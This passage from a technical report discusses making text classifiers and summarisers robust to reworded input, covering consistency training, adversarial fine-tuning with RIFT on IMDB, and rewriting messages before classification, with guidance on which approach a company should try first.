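The results are mixed. With a BART model on news articles, the relative loss in ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary, was 0.6 per cent after paraphrasing, compared with 1.8 per cent for SMART, an older consistency method. SMART did slightly better with synonyms. The paper reports an average loss of 0.12 per cent for its own method, which is less than half the average size of the three figures behind it, probably because a gain on one kind of change cancelled losses on the others.

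On XSum, a second set of news summaries, the new method lost more than SMART on average. When a T5 model summarised medical articles, typing errors lowered the new method's score by 32 per cent and SMART's by 5 per cent, though the new method's summaries changed less in meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that part of such losses may reflect acceptable rewording of the summary. A developer should have people check the facts in a sample of replies before choosing this method over a simpler penalty. The new method does not help a classifier, whose answer has only one segment.

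### Training against the worst wording

Consistency training usually takes the altered input x′ from a prepared list. *Adversarial fine-tuning* instead searches during training for the alteration that changes the model's probabilities most, then trains on it. The search takes extra computation for every example, and training often needs several times as many updates.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), writing when BERT was still a common choice, argued in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful features from pretraining. Texts with substituted words differ from the pretraining text, so learning to handle them moves the model further from its starting point, and the longer training adds to the effect. In their measurements, the weights moved further from their original values as training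 went on, and further still when robustness counted for more in the loss.

Their method, RIFT, adds a third term to the loss:

L = −log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂)) + α L_info

Here x̂ is the worst version the search found. L_info is small when the fine-tuned model's features for an altered review match the pretrained model's features for the original better than they match its features for other reviews. The comparison uses only reviews with the same label, so that the term does not interfere with separating positive from negative reviews.

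The researchers attacked models trained on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, with two word-substitution searches. The percentages of reviews that the models still classified correctly were:

| Model and search | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Genetic | 38.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| BERT, PWWS | 40.7 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| RoBERTa, Genetic | 42.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
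| RoBERTa, PWWS | 45.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial fine-tuning itself, and RIFT added about 2 or 3 points. Both the adversarially tuned BERT model and the RIFT version scored only about 78 per cent on unaltered reviews, much lower than the roughly 90 per cent BERT normally scores on IMDB after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests covered only word substitutions, so they don't show how the models would handle typos or whole paraphrases.

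All three columns describe fine-tuned models, and the study has no measurement from before fine-tuning, so these figures do not prove that fine-tuning created the weakness. The 38.1 per cent could reflect a weakness that BERT already had. RIFT's advantage over adversarial fine-tuning shows that staying close to the pretrained features helps during adversarial training, but it does not show that ordinary training destroyed those features.

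One of the study's comparisons also complicates the forgetting argument. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values should limit forgetting too, but it scored 73.9 per cent against the Genetic search, slightly less than adversarial fine-tuning alone. Dong and colleagues respond that distance between weights is a poor measure of which features the model retains.

A more direct test would be to train only an output layer on the frozen BERT model, attack it with the same search and compare it with the fully fine-tuned model. If the frozen model kept more of its accuracy, that would be evidence that fine-tuning had done damage, and LP-FT would be a remedy to try that needs less compute than RIFT.

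### Correcting or rewriting messages before classification

The company can also leave the classifier unchanged and make its input look more like the training data. The simplest step is to convert messages written entirely in capitals to lower case. This takes a single line of code and might have prevented most of the errors that capitals caused in the home-assistant classifier. However, it removes any information that the capitals carried, such as the difference between the month "May" and the verb "may".

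A spelling corrector fixes errors such as "cancle", but it can also wrongly change names, product codes and words from other languages. To limit this, the company can add its product names to the dictionary, leave anything with digits unchanged and correct only words that aren't in the dictionary. The corrector still cannot detect an error that produces another real word, as when "send" becomes "end".

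A language model can rewrite whole messages in familiar wording, which helps with synonyms and indirect requests. BINDIntent and the rewriting rules for robots showed that rewriting can correct many failures without retraining. The rewriter can also drop a "not", turn a question into a request or choose the wrong meaning for a vague message. The classifier then gives a confident answer to something the customer never wrote. Staff who see only the rewritten text cannot spot the mistake, so the system should store both the original message and the rewrite.

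Even rare mistakes by the rewriter can cancel the benefit, because most messages need no help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages have unfamiliar wording and the classifier gets 18 of these wrong. The rewriter fixes half of those errors, or nine messages. The classifier gets 828 of the 900 ordinary messages right, but if rewriting spoils 1 per cent of those, it adds about eight errors. The net gain is about one message in a thousand, and every message requires an extra model call.

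Rewriting only the messages on which the classifier is unsure reduces both the harm and the cost. But it misses confident errors, which a model that relies on keywords can make. For important requests, the company can classify both the original and the rewritten message and send the case to a person if the labels differ. It can also take a vote over several rewordings, but this multiplies the number of calls and fails when the classifier gets most of the rewordings wrong.

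The company should test the rewriter and the classifier together, using the same original and reworded messages as before. The original messages show how often rewriting does harm. The reworded ones should include changes that nobody considered when writing the rewriter's prompt, such as sarcasm or two requests in one message.

### What the company should try first

Engineers can first sort the existing failures by kind and check which ones also occur in the starting checkpoint. If capitals or spelling cause the failures, a small correction to the text before classification can fix them. Engineers who expect to edit the instruction can add ten or more varied instructions to the next training run. If the instruction will never change, they can focus on the messages instead.

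For synonyms and indirect requests, the company should next collect messages from other channels and replace some of the training messages with checked paraphrases. If a large gap remains and the company has many unlabelled messages, a consistency penalty is worth trying. Debiasing is suitable when the company can access the model's weights but cannot retrain it. Adversarial fine-tuning is hard to justify for ordinary customers, but it may suit a spam filter if spammers search for wording that gets through.

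How far to go depends on u, the share of messages with unfamiliar wording. The following figures are invented, apart from the first row, which continues the earlier example of a classifier with 92 per cent clean and 82 per cent perturbed accuracy. The last three columns give overall accuracy in per cent:

| Version | Clean | Perturbed | u = 5% | u = 20% | u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 92 | 82 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
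| Varied messages | 91 | 88 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| Varied messages and consistency penalty | 89 | 89 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

The version with the penalty has no drop in accuracy, but it is the most accurate only when more than two thirds of messages have unfamiliar wording. Training on varied messages improves on the current classifier's overall accuracy once more than one message in seven has unfamiliar wording. Below one in seven, the company might keep the current classifier and have staff review its least certain answers, unless the errors fall mainly on one group of customers or a wrong label has especially serious consequences.
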